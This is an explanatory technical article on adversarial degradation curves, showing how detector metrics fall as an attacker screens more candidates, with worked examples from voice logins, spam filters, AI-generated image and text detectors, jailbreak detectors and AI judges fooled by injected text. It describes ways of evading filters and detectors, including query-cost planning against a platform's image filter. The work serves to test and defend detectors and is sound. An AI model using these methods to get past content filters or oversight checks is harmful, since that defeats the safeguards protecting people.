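# Adversarial degradation curves: how a detector's performance falls as an attacker searches harder

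## Detectors, thresholds and the attacker who tries again

An adversarial degradation curve plots a detector's performance against how much an attacker may search. A detector here is any system that scores each item and accepts it as genuine or rejects it depending on whether the score reaches a threshold. Voice logins, fingerprint readers, spam filters and programs that screen chatbot prompts all work this way. Testers often use attack items picked at random or fixed in advance. An attacker who can produce many candidates and keep the best one gets through more often than such tests suggest, and the curve shows how much more often as the number of candidates grows.

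Suppose a bank lets its customers log in by voice. The software compares the caller's speech with a recording that the customer made on enrolling, and it returns a score, higher for voices that are closer to the customer's. The bank has chosen a threshold at which one random stranger in a hundred gets in. (The figure is invented, and lax. The US standards institute NIST has tightened the false match rate it allows, meaning the share of different people whom a system takes for the same person, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*.)

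Now suppose an attacker wants one particular customer's account and can find a hundred strangers willing to record a sentence. The attacker runs all hundred recordings through a copy of the bank's software, and only the stranger with the highest score calls the bank. If each stranger has an independent 1% chance of reaching the threshold, the chance that all hundred fall short is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. So the attacker gets in about 63% of the time. Because the attack takes only one call, a rule that locks the account after three failures is never triggered.

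The attacker needs the same software as the bank and access to the customer's enrolment recording or an equally good substitute. Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues (2019) made both assumptions when they studied this kind of search in *Voice Biometrics Security*. They concede that neither is necessarily realistic for an attacker, but they aimed to study the worst case, which a bank or vendor may still want to know.

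The bank's 1% is still correct for callers who make no effort to resemble anybody, whom voice researchers call zero-effort impostors. The ISO/IEC (2021) standard for testing biometric performance also excludes from its scope error rates for people who deliberately try to subvert the system.

### The basic measures

Ten invented scores are enough to calculate every measure in the later sections. Five are for customers logging in to their own accounts, and five are for strangers trying to get into someone else's.

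| Who is calling | Scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine customers | 55, 65, 70, 75, 85 | 70 |
| Strangers | 43, 53, 58, 63, 73 | 58 |

Put the threshold at 64, and let the system accept any score that reaches it. Four of the five customers get in, so the genuine acceptance rate is 80%. One of the five strangers gets in as well (the one with 73), so the false acceptance rate is 20%. In general, if $p(s \mid \text{attack})$ is the distribution of attack scores and $\tau$ is the threshold, the false acceptance rate is the part of that distribution lying above the threshold:

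$$\mathrm{FAR}(\tau) = \int_{\tau}^{\infty} p(s \mid \text{attack})\, ds$$

Raising the threshold can only lower this rate or leave it alone, and the same goes for the genuine acceptance rate. That is the bargain in every detector of this kind. A threshold together with the two rates it produces is an operating point, and the ten scores allow several:

| Threshold | Genuine acceptance | False acceptance |
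|---|---|---|
| 74 | 40% | 0% |
| 64 | 80% | 20% |
| 60 | 80% | 40% |
| 54 | 100% | 60% |

A threshold of 60 is a bad choice because it lets in one more stranger than 64 and no more customers. Which of the other three is best depends on how much a turned-away customer costs the bank compared with a successful thief. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots genuine acceptance against false acceptance for every possible threshold.

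The area under that curve, called the AUC, equals the probability that a random genuine item outscores a random attack item. With five customers and five strangers, there are 25 pairs. The customer with 55 outscores two strangers, the customers with 65 and 70 outscore four each, and the customers with 75 and 85 outscore all five. That makes 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.80. A detector that scored at random would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, give the usual reason for preferring AUC to accuracy, which is that accuracy depends on the threshold and different users rightly want different thresholds.

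Separation is the last of the basic measures. It is the gap between the two means, divided by the pooled standard deviation, which is the typical spread of scores within a group:

$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{genuine}} - \mu_{\text{attack}}}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{genuine}} + \sigma^2_{\text{attack}}\right)}}$$

In both groups the scores lie 15, 5, 0, 5 and 15 points from the mean. The squares of those distances average 100, so the standard deviation is 10 in each group, and the separation is (70 − 58)/10 = 1.2. (Dividing by four instead of five, the common correction for small samples, would give 1.07.) If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a separation of 1.2 would imply an AUC of 0.80, which happens to match the count above. Real scores may not follow such curves, and then the AUC can differ from the value implied by the separation.

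Neither AUC nor separation shows how a detector will perform at the threshold in use. In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) looked for tampering with a surgical robot's data and used AUC to compare detectors, but they warn that it "is not a deployment figure". A few clean recordings with very suspicious scores barely change the AUC, but they determine the threshold once an operator has fixed a false-alarm rate. The opposite tail also matters when an attacker searches, because the search finds the few strangers with unusually high scores, who hardly change the AUC or the separation.

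Ten scores, five from customers and five from strangers, are enough to show how searching helps an attacker. An attacker who can screen all five strangers will send the one who scored 73, who clears a threshold of 64 every time. The false acceptance rate is 20% per candidate (one stranger picked at random) but 100% per attack (a search through all five). Against the chosen stranger, the AUC is only 0.4, because only two of the five customers score above 73.

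### Which error is which

So far a high score has meant "genuine", and the attacker has wanted a high one. Identity checks use this convention, and so do all the sections below. Much of the research on attack detection uses the opposite convention. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. There a high score means "attack", and the detector flags any prompt whose score exceeds the threshold. The attack is the positive class, so a true positive is an attack that the detector catches, and a false positive is a harmless prompt that it flags.

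An attack that gets through is therefore a false acceptance in identity checks and a false negative, or miss, in attack detection. "False alarm" and "miss" are more confusing terms because their meanings swap between the two fields. Sholokhov and colleagues use "false alarm" for a stranger whom the system accepts, while in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (2023) it is a clean text that the detector flags as an attack. In voice verification, a miss is a genuine speaker whom the system rejects.

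| What happens | Identity check | Spam or attack detector |
|---|---|---|
| An attack item gets through | false acceptance, "false alarm" | false negative, "miss" |
| A genuine item fails | false rejection, "miss" | false positive, "false alarm" |
| A genuine item gets through | genuine acceptance | true negative |
| An attack item fails | correct rejection | true positive, detection |

To translate a result, we first reverse the sign of the score and of the threshold, so that a high score means genuine again. The false acceptance rate is then one minus the true positive rate, and the genuine acceptance rate is one minus the false positive rate. For example, a jailbreak detector that catches 90% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless prompts has a false acceptance rate of 10% and a genuine acceptance rate of 95%. AUC needs no conversion. Hendrycks and Gimpel describe it as the chance that an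 adversarial example outscores a clean one, while *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* relates it to the chance that a clean example outscores an adversarial one. These are the same number if high scores mean adversarial in the first case and clean in the second.

The two fields differ in policy as well as vocabulary. Identity checks usually cap false acceptance, as in the NIST figures, and the system's owner tolerates however many genuine users the threshold rejects. Attack detectors mostly cap false alarms instead. Tehabsim and colleagues score a set of harmless prompts and choose a threshold that only 1% or 5% of them exceed. In identity-check terms, this fixes genuine acceptance at 99% or 95% on those prompts and leaves false acceptance uncapped.

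Much of this preference comes from the number of decisions a detector makes. The robot monitor that Zhang and colleagues describe scores 227 milliseconds at a time, so it makes 15,850 decisions in an hour of surgery. A false alarm rate of 1% per decision would mean about 158 alarms an hour with nobody attacking. In other settings, one false alarm does more harm than one miss. For spam filtering, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, regard a legitimate email in the spam folder as much more harmful than a spam message in the inbox, so they compute AUC over only the part of the ROC curve where the filter flags at most a tenth of legitimate mail.

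### The degradation curve and its names

With the direction settled, the curve itself takes little to define. Keep the detector as it is. For each search budget N, let the attacker produce N candidates and submit the one that the detector scores highest. Work out the chosen measure with these winners in place of random attack items, and plot the result against N. For false acceptance at a threshold $\tau$, with candidate scores $s_1, \dots, s_N$, the height of the curve is

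$$\mathrm{FAR}_N(\tau) = \Pr\left[\max(s_1, \dots, s_N) \ge \tau\right].$$

At N = 1 this is the ordinary false acceptance rate, so a conventional test supplies only the first point of the curve. The bank's curve starts at 1% and reaches about 63% at N = 100. False acceptance rises with the budget, while AUC and separation fall. Genuine acceptance stays the same because the attacker's search does not change genuine customers' scores and the threshold has not moved. Biggio and colleagues observe that fake fingerprints and faces likewise raise false acceptance at any given threshold without changing genuine acceptance, which shifts the whole ROC curve to the right.

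Researchers have not settled on a name for this plot. The closest measure in the literature is the "worst-case false alarm rate with N impostors" of Sholokhov and colleagues, which applies the definition above to voices, using "false alarm" in its identity-check sense. To estimate it, they pick an enrolled speaker at random, draw N other speakers, keep the one whose recordings score highest on average against the enrolled speaker, and record how often that person's recordings pass the threshold. They repeat this for many enrolled speakers and average the results. The procedure differs slightly from the formula because it selects the best person, not the single best recording. With one impostor, the measure reduces to the standard false alarm rate. The follow-up paper, *Extrapolating False Alarm Rates in Automatic Speaker Verification* (Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2020), keeps the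 same closest-impostor attacker.

Research on image classifiers uses similar plots, but the horizontal axis usually measures something other than search. The attacker makes slight changes to one image, and the budget limits the size of those changes. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends an "accuracy versus perturbation budget" curve as one of the most useful diagnostics. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) uses the term "Accuracy-Perturbation Curve". In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) define the height of a "robustness–perturbation curve" at budget $\varepsilon$ as the share of inputs for which the smallest successful alteration is larger than $\varepsilon$. A similar definition works for a search through candidates. Each item has a break budget, the smallest budget at which an attack on it succeeds,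 and the share of items unbroken at N is the share whose break budget exceeds N.

The size of an attacker's change and the number of tries are separate limits, and a detector could do well against one and badly against the other. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) plots them separately, in two "robustness curves" for each defence. One plots accuracy against the size of the perturbation. The other plots accuracy against attack strength, counted in iterations or queries to the model, and is much closer to a degradation curve. Dong and colleagues consider a defence that takes 100 iterations to break completely more resistant than one that takes 10, even though both end at zero accuracy. The "Verifier Robustness Curve" in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) uses another budget, the share of a server's response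 that the attacker controls. The detector in that case is a program that decides whether a simulated break-in worked.

The general idea goes back at least to an April 2014 paper by Biggio and colleagues in an IEEE journal. At the time, designers mostly tested classifiers on held-out data, which assumes that future data will resemble past data. An adversary who reacts to the classifier breaks that assumption. Biggio and colleagues proposed that designers instead specify the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, simulate the best attack possible within those limits, and measure the "performance degradation". In the spam example, capability is the maximum number of words the spammer may add or disguise in each message. Repeating the evaluation while raising that maximum from zero, which is equivalent to the usual test on held-out data, shows how gracefully the filter's performance declines.

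They present the framework as a formal and more general version of ideas already in the literature, and cite earlier papers that had measured how performance changed as the share of corrupted training data grew. Biggio and Roli (2017) named the plot in a later survey, *Wild Patterns*. They call it a "security evaluation curve" and define it as the extent to which performance drops, more or less gracefully, under attacks of increasing strength. In their examples, strength means the amount of perturbation in a test item or the number of poisoned points in the training data. The number of candidates, which is the measure that matters to the bank, is a special case they did not single out.

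The survey also disputes dating the field from 2014, when researchers found that barely visible changes to an image could fool deep neural networks. Spam researchers had been defeating linear filters with a few well-chosen words since 2004, and fake fingerprints made of plastic-like materials had fooled biometric systems even earlier. The advice to draw the whole curve has spread more slowly than the attacks. Scionis and colleagues write in 2026 that "robustness is a function, not a point," and complain that the standard benchmarks for image classifiers still report results at one attack budget.

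## What counts as search budget

An attacker's budget can be a number of images, a number of guesses, an amount of change or a sum of money. The documentation of the HEART Library, a toolkit for testing image models, advises testers to measure performance as a function of "attack effort", such as the size of the alteration or the number of queries to the model. The bank example used a different measure, the number of candidates.

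The measured budget of an attack can change with the unit used. Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2026), in *Certification of Real Images through Calibrated Content Authentication*, built a detector that certifies an image as authentic only if known image generators cannot reproduce it closely. To simulate an attack, they generated 100 images from one prompt and scored them on their own copy of the detector. They kept the image with the highest score, then altered its pixels slightly to raise its score further.

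| Unit | What it counts | Budget in this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Items the attacker produces | 100 images |
| Queries | Items sent to the detector under attack | 1, the final submission |
| Optimisation steps | Successive small changes, each starting from the last | A run of them, on the best image only |
| Size of change | How far an item may move from its original | Zero while screening, then up to 8/255 of the brightness range at each pixel |
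| Share of the input | How much of what the detector reads comes from the attacker | All of it |
| Time or money | What the search costs | 19.5 minutes on one graphics processor to score the 100 |

The attack failed. The best of the 100 candidates scored 0.0148, and the alteration raised its score to 0.0154, still below the threshold of 0.0365. Hashmi and colleagues limit the result to one prompt, 100 candidates and an alteration of that size.

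### Why a curve in one unit is not a curve in another

Each curve varies one of these quantities and holds the others fixed. Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy against the size of the change with each attack's number of iterations or queries fixed, then against iterations or queries with the size fixed (at 8/255 for one set of small photographs). The two curves for a given attack and classifier therefore share at most one setting, so readers can't work out the rest of one curve from the other.

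Time is an especially misleading unit because it also depends on how fast the detector runs. The detector of Hashmi and colleagues takes 11.67 seconds to score an image, while conventional detectors take milliseconds. In the 19.5 minutes an attacker would need to score 100 images with the slow detector, they could score about 117,000 with one that takes 10 milliseconds per image. If the two detectors had identical curves over the number of candidates, the slow one would look far more robust when plotted against time. A faster processor would remove some of that advantage without changing any scores.

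If search budget is measured in money, even the ranking of attackers' methods can depend on model prices. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, studied systems that generate many answers with language models and submit one that a checker accepts. On a set of programming problems, always using the strongest model was the best policy when every model cost the same per token. With the same models and answers, but prices proportional to model size, that policy fell 0.9 percentage points short of the best choice.

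The share of the input that an attacker controls can be converted to a number of characters, which limits the attack, but a better search needs fewer characters. Fujiyama and Shamim found that a fixed rule for confirming break-ins failed once the attacker controlled 2% of the server's response, while the median AI judge did not fail until 50%. For a response of median length, those shares are about 6 and 157 characters. These figures come from a fixed list of deceptive texts. When Fujiyama and Shamim searched for the shortest text that worked, three characters were enough against simple text-matching rules, and a median of 20 to 79 was enough against four AI judges.

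Even the term "break budget" is ambiguous without a unit. *CivicBench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated political video, measures it in gray levels, the steps in which a pixel's brightness changes. It divides the distance between a clip's score and the threshold by the distance an attack can move the score with a change of one gray level. If a clip is 0.3 inside the threshold and one gray level moves its score by 0.1, the break budget is three gray levels. This division works because the score changes roughly linearly with the permitted change. It would not work for a budget counted in candidates, because the second hundred candidates add much less to the best score than the first hundred.

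### A hundred calls or one

The attacker at the bank privately screened recordings of a hundred strangers and submitted only the best. Suppose a second attacker plays the same hundred recordings to the login, one after another. The best recording reaches the threshold exactly when at least one of the hundred does, so the two attackers succeed or fail together, each with a 63% chance. They occupy the same point on a degradation curve plotted against the number of candidates.

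If the bank locks the account after three failures, the attacker at the login has a 3% chance of success, while the attacker with the private copy still has a 63% chance. NIST's rules for biometric logins are more lenient. They allow five consecutive failures, then require a delay of at least 30 seconds before each further attempt, and disable the biometric after 50. If the system also checks for fakes such as masks, the limits are 10 and 100. Fifty tries at 1% each would give the attacker a 39% chance of success and involve more than 22 minutes of enforced waiting. NIST does not accept voice comparison, so a bank could not meet these rules with the system in the example.

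NIST's false match rate of 1 in 10,000 makes such generous limits tolerable, because 50 tries at that rate succeed only 0.5% of the time. But an attacker who can privately screen 10,000 independent candidates again has a 63% chance of success, with one submission and no failures for the system to count. A retry limit therefore caps N only for live attempts. To defend against private screening, the bank has to keep its software and its customers' enrolment recordings away from the attacker, or require something besides a voice. NIST takes the second approach, allowing biometrics only together with a physical device such as a phone or key.

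Live queries also differ in price. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) makes the point that a query which the detector flags as bad can trigger further checks, while an unflagged query is cheap. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, worked through the case of someone trying to get explicit images past the filter on X, which allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after 5 to 10 violations. They price an attack as

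$$\text{cost} = c \cdot N_{\text{flagged}} + N_{\text{unflagged}},$$

where $c$ is the price of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one. Existing attacks get about half their queries flagged, so an account with a limit of ten violations lasts for about 20 posts. At that rate, 10,000 queries would use up 500 accounts. If none were flagged, five accounts would be enough for a day's work. Avoiding flags at any price is no answer either. Salmani and colleagues calculate that some stealthy attacks send a million unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, and that the million would take about 400 accounts while the hundred would take 10.

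### What the attacker can see

The attacker needs a score for each candidate to choose the best of a hundred. An "accept" or "reject" answer identifies the candidates that pass, but it gives no way to rank the rejected ones by how close they came to passing.

Dong and colleagues distinguish four levels of attacker knowledge. With full access to a model, an attacker can calculate which small change to an item would raise its score fastest. With only the scores, the attacker can estimate that direction by trying changes and watching the result. With only accept or reject decisions, the attacker can still locate the boundary between the two, but this takes many queries. According to Salmani and colleagues, the first such attack on large image classifiers needed more than 100,000 queries, and later ones needed 10 to 1,000 times fewer. At the fourth level, the attacker builds a substitute model,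 searches on that and hopes the result also works on the original.

An image classifier with no defences was 92.6% accurate on unaltered photographs. With changes limited to 8/255, Dong and colleagues reduced its accuracy to zero, both with full access to the model and with only its scores and up to 20,000 queries. When they ran the full-access attack on a substitute model and transferred the altered images, the classifier's accuracy was still 70%. The size limit was the same in all three cases, so a plot of accuracy against size would need a separate curve for each kind of access.

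A simple formula shows what a substitute costs in a search through candidates. Biau (2026), in *The Random Analyst*, derived it for researchers who try many analyses and report the most favourable, but the mathematics is the same for an attacker choosing among strangers. Suppose the substitute's scores and the real detector's scores both follow bell curves and have correlation $r$. Measured in standard deviations from the mean, the real score of the candidate that the substitute ranks highest is

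$$r M_N + \sqrt{1 - r^2}\, E,$$

where $M_N$ is the highest of N independent substitute scores and $E$ is an ordinary random draw. The search improves only the part that the two detectors share. The best of a hundred lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the bank's threshold lies 2.33 above it. With a perfect copy the attacker succeeds 63% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8 this falls to about 32%, and with 0.5 to about 11%, which is still eleven times the rate for a random stranger.

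### Near-duplicates and repeated checks

So far the hundred recordings have come from a hundred strangers. If one stranger instead records the sentence a hundred times, the nominal N is still 100, but most of what determines how closely the voice resembles the customer's is the same in every recording, so choosing among the recordings cannot improve that part of the match.

According to Biau, when every pair of candidates has the same correlation $\rho$, the average gain from taking the best of N is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it would be if the candidates were independent. With $\rho = 0.75$ the gain halves, so the best of a hundred averages only 1.25 standard deviations above the mean, about as high as the best of six independent candidates. If the candidates are identical, the search gains nothing. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) reports a simulation of 500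 trading strategies with no real merit, in which the best score averaged 3.26 when the strategies were independent and 0.77 when they were perfectly correlated, close to the 0.75 expected from a single strategy.

It is tempting to replace the nominal N with an effective one, but the right replacement depends on the measure. For the average score, the hundred correlated recordings are worth six. For the chance of passing the bank's 1% threshold they are worth about twelve, because the stranger may happen to sound like the customer, and then the whole batch benefits. A common formula from survey statistics gives a third answer:

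$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}.$$

For N = 100 and $\rho = 0.75$, the formula gives only 1.3. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, apply it to repeated answers from a language model and explain why it would mislead here. The formula is exact for estimating an average success rate, but its value never exceeds $1/\rho$ however many tries there are, while the chance of at least one success keeps rising as long as further tries have some chance of succeeding. They also show that the familiar $1-(1-p)^N$ is an upper bound on that chance when the tries share a hidden success rate that varies from case to case.

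Whether the nominal N is a cautious choice depends on what it is used for. *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026) describes an automated search for strategies in which each new find must beat a threshold that rises with the number already tried. The nominal count is safer there, because near-duplicates would lower the effective count and the threshold with it. In a detector test, the nominal count can overstate how much searching the detector withstood. For example, 10,000 near-copies of one item would be recorded as N = 10,000, although they amount to a much smaller search.

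Checking the same candidate again adds even less. If a detector always gives the same file the same score, resubmitting a rejected recording never works. At a live login, a different microphone or background noise may change the score, so a second try might succeed. Iyengar's model covers both situations, and those in between, by giving each candidate its own fixed probability of acceptance on each check. Suppose 1% of single tries succeed. If every candidate has a 1% chance on each check, an attacker who plays one recording a hundred times has a 63% chance of being accepted at least once. If instead one candidate in a hundred always passes and the rest never do, that chance is 1%. Trying each candidate once can't distinguish these cases because the expected success rate is 1% in both.

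Iyengar found strong dependence between real checks. Eight AI judges assessed 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems, and a judge picked at random accepted a wrong answer about 51% of the time. If every judgement had been an independent draw at that rate, six or more judges would have accepted about 15% of the answers, but in fact that many accepted a third. Taking the majority of nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance of wrong answers slightly, from 50.7% to 53.4%, but on a set of science questions the same method cut acceptance by a quarter. So repeated checks sometimes help a defender, but one cannot tell how much from the number of checks.

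### Blind and guided search

In a blind search, like the bank attacker's, the order of the candidates makes no difference. The attacker could shuffle the hundred recordings and the same one would still be the best. In a guided search, each candidate builds on the last, so the order matters and the thousandth candidate is usually much better than the first.

Even a simple guided search can save many queries. Suppose an attacker who sees only accept or reject has one image that the filter passes and one that it blocks, and wants to find where on the line between them the filter's decision changes. Checking a thousand evenly spaced blends in order could take up to a thousand queries. Starting in the middle and halving the interval each time takes ten. But the best method also depends on how much worse a flagged query is for the attacker than an unflagged one. Halving gets about half its queries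 flagged, while a walk from the accepted end gets only the last one flagged. If a flagged query counts as much as $c$ unflagged ones, Salmani and colleagues therefore split the interval in the ratio 1 to $c$. When $c$ is 1,000, the weighted query total for plain halving is about 2.5 times that of their method.

Guidance also matters when the size of the change stays the same. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, compares random noise with alterations optimised against a group of detectors, testing both on a detector left out of the group. Noise lowered AUC by 9.8% to 15.9%, while optimised alterations of the same maximum size lowered it by 64.8% to 86.8%. The noise was not the best of many random draws, so the gap does not measure guided search against an equally long blind search. It does show that readers can infer little about a change's effect from its size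 unless the tester also states how the attacker chose it.

Many attackers would combine blind and guided search, as Hashmi and colleagues did. Their guided stage closed less than 3% of the gap that the blind stage had left, whereas alterations with the same size limit reduced the accuracy of all twenty conventional detectors in their comparison to below 2%. Because they refined only one image, we can't tell whether their own detector is much harder to fool or the approximate version of it that they used to guide the changes was a poor substitute.

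### One search for many targets

An attacker with more than one target can search separately for each or reuse one result. If the bank has a thousand customers and the attacker has the same hundred strangers, scoring every stranger against every customer takes 100,000 comparisons, although the number of recordings is still 100. If the matches are independent, about 634 customers will have at least one stranger who can get into their account. An attacker who must use the same stranger on every account gets into only ten on average, or 18 or 19 with the best of the hundred. Some real voices may resemble many customers, which would make reuse more attractive. Reuse also needs only one try per account, so it would never trigger a per-account retry limit.

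Reuse works much better when the targets share a weakness. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026) attacked three detectors of AI-generated images with one set of altered images. All three detectors pass an image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. The autoencoder inside an image generator tends to rebuild that generator's own images more accurately than photographs, so the detectors treat a large rebuilding error as a sign of a genuine photograph. The attack alters a generated image so that the autoencoder rebuilds it badly. This requires access to the autoencoder, which is often public, but no queries to the detectors.

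Demchenko and colleagues used 300 generated images and 100 photographs, altered only the generated ones, and raised the maximum permitted change from 1/255 to 10/255. AUC had generally fallen to 0.5, equivalent to guessing, or lower by 3/255 or 4/255. In one version of the attack, AUC for one detector levelled off near 0.4 and then rose slightly. Since a larger limit still permits every smaller change, that rise reflects the attack rather than an improvement in the detector.

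This degradation curve plots performance against the size of the alteration, and almost nothing about it applies to a curve over the number of candidates. The attack took 20 optimisation steps per image at every size, so points further right allow larger alterations but use no more steps. The curve starts at unaltered images, whereas a curve over candidates starts at N = 1. An attacker who generated a million images and submitted the best one unaltered would still be at zero on this axis.

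## How choosing the best of N candidates changes AUC, false acceptance and separation

An attacker who generates a million images and submits the best one unaltered is doing something simple enough to calculate. The best of N candidates scores below some value $x$ only if every one of them does. If the candidates are independent, and $F(x)$ is the chance that a single candidate scores below $x$, then

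$$\Pr[\max(s_1, \dots, s_N) < x] = F(x)^N.$$

All three curves follow from this formula and the distribution of genuine scores.

False acceptance needs only one value of $F$. A single candidate reaches the threshold $\tau$ with probability $p$, so $F(\tau) = 1 - p$ and

$$\mathrm{FAR}_N(\tau) = 1 - (1-p)^N.$$

This calculation gave the bank's attacker a 63% chance. While $Np$ is small, the result is close to $Np$, so trying ten times as many candidates produces nearly ten times as many break-ins. Once $Np$ passes 1, the curve flattens and approaches 100%. The curve depends on the attack distribution only through $p$, so two attackers with the same fraction of passing candidates have the same false acceptance curve, even if their candidates' scores are otherwise quite different.

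AUC depends on more of the distribution. A genuine item with score $g$ outscores the whole search with probability $F(g)^N$, and AUC is the average of this over genuine items:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_N = \int F(g)^N \, p(g \mid \text{genuine}) \, dg.$$

In the bank's ten invented scores, the fractions of strangers that the five customers outscore are 0.4, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1, and their average is the AUC of 0.80 found earlier. Squaring each fraction before averaging gives 0.688, the AUC against the higher-scoring of two strangers picked at random (possibly the same one twice).

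Separation depends on the mean and standard deviation of the winning score. The winner's density is $N F(x)^{N-1} f(x)$, where $f$ is the density for one candidate. For normal scores, the mean and standard deviation have no simple general formula but are easy to compute numerically. As N grows, the winners' mean rises and their spread shrinks, because they come from a narrow range at the top of the distribution.

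### A worked example

Suppose attack scores are normal with mean 0 and genuine scores are normal with mean 3, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 lets in 1% of random attack items and 75% of genuine ones. The threshold stays fixed throughout, although a defender who expects a search could raise it, which would reject more genuine items.

| N | AUC | False acceptance per attack | Mean winning score | Standard deviation of winning score | Separation |
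|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 9.6% | 1.54 | 0.59 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 63% | 2.51 | 0.43 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | over 99.9% | 3.24 | 0.35 | −0.3 |

AUC, false acceptance and separation worsen at different speeds because each compares the best candidate's score with something different. False acceptance compares it with a fixed score, 2.33, so the rate rises abruptly, from 10% at about 10 candidates to 90% at about 230.

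AUC depends on how often the best candidate outscores a random genuine item, and some genuine items are much harder to outscore than others. A genuine item that scores 2 has an even chance of losing to the best of 30 candidates. For one that scores 3, it takes about 510 candidates to reach even odds, and for one that scores 4, about 22,000. Roughly two thirds of genuine items score between 2 and 4, so the fall in AUC is spread over a far wider range of N than the rise in false acceptance.

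Separation falls as the average score of the winning candidate rises. That average rises by 1.54 points with the first tenfold increase in search, 0.97 with the second and 0.73 with the third. The winners' scores also become less spread out, which partly offsets the fall, because separation is the difference between the two means divided by the pooled standard deviation. At N = 10 the means are only 1.46 apart, but the pooled standard deviation has dropped to 0.82, so separation is 1.8.

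A tester could therefore describe the same detector very differently depending on the metric. At N = 10 its AUC is almost exactly 0.9, the level that Zhang and colleagues used to define the weakest tampering their robot monitor could detect, but false acceptance has risen almost tenfold. At N = 1,000 the detector accepts nearly every attack, yet a genuine item still outscores the winning attack 41% of the time.

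### Why AUC can fall below one half

An AUC of 0.5 normally means that a detector is guessing, so 0.41 looks impossible for a detector that started at 0.98. But one half is the score for guessing only when the attack item is as random as the genuine one. Suppose a detector is completely useless and its scores for genuine and attack items have the same distribution. A genuine item and N candidates are then N + 1 interchangeable items, and the genuine one comes top with probability

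$$\mathrm{AUC}_N = \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

A useless detector would have an AUC of 0.09 against the best of ten candidates and 0.001 against the best of a thousand. The example detector's AUC of 0.41 at a thousand candidates shows that it is still much more informative than a useless one, but not enough to withstand a search that long. Its AUC falls below one half at about N = 450, where the average winning candidate scores the same as the average genuine item and separation falls to zero.

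Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, measured this effect on detectors of AI-written text. They had the language model GPT-2 continue news articles, used a second model to write ten paraphrases of each continuation, and kept the one that the detector scored as least machine-like. One of the detectors, DetectGPT, compares how probable a text is under a language model with how probable slightly altered versions are. Its best variant had an AUC of 0.976 on the original machine text, 0.587 after a single paraphrase and 0.202 against the best of ten.

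The most robust detector in that test was a large classifier trained by OpenAI, whose AUC fell only from 0.995 with one paraphrase to 0.983 with the best of ten. However, at the threshold that flags 1% of human texts, its false acceptance rate rose from 7.5% to 20.8%. If each of the ten paraphrases had an independent 7.5% chance of evading the detector, at least one would have succeeded 54% of the time. That the actual rate was much lower suggests that some passages are hard to disguise however many times the attacker paraphrases them. A later section covers such differences between targets.

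### The upper tail

Since a search returns only the top of the attack distribution, the shape of that top determines how fast AUC and separation fall. For a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of N lies at roughly

$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}.$$

This grows very slowly. It also overshoots at practical budgets, giving 3.03 for N = 100 where the true average is 2.51, and 3.72 for N = 1,000 where it is 3.24. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give the usual correction, which subtracts

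$$\sigma\,\frac{\ln\ln N + \ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln N}}$$

and removes most of the error.

The best score grows slowly with N, so each further point takes many more candidates. *Whether or Where?* (2026) estimates that an attacker who wants one more point needs about $e^{a_N/\sigma^2}$ times as many candidates, where $a_N$ is the score that one candidate in N exceeds. This multiplier increases with the score already reached. In the example, one candidate in 100 exceeds 2.33 and one in about 2,270 exceeds 3.33, so gaining that point takes 23 times as many candidates. The next point multiplies the number needed by a further 58.

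A detector with normally distributed attack scores therefore has some protection, because the attacker needs more and more candidates for each further gain in score. This holds only if the scores stay normal far beyond the range that most tests reach. Suppose the attack distribution is unchanged up to the threshold, but above it the share of candidates exceeding a score $x$ is $0.01 \times (2.33/x)^3$. This distribution has a heavy tail, so very high scores are much more common than under a normal curve. Alternatively, suppose no candidate can score above 2, and scores below 2 keep their normal shape.

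| N | AUC, normal attack scores | AUC, heavy tail above the threshold | AUC, no attack score above 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | 0.41 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

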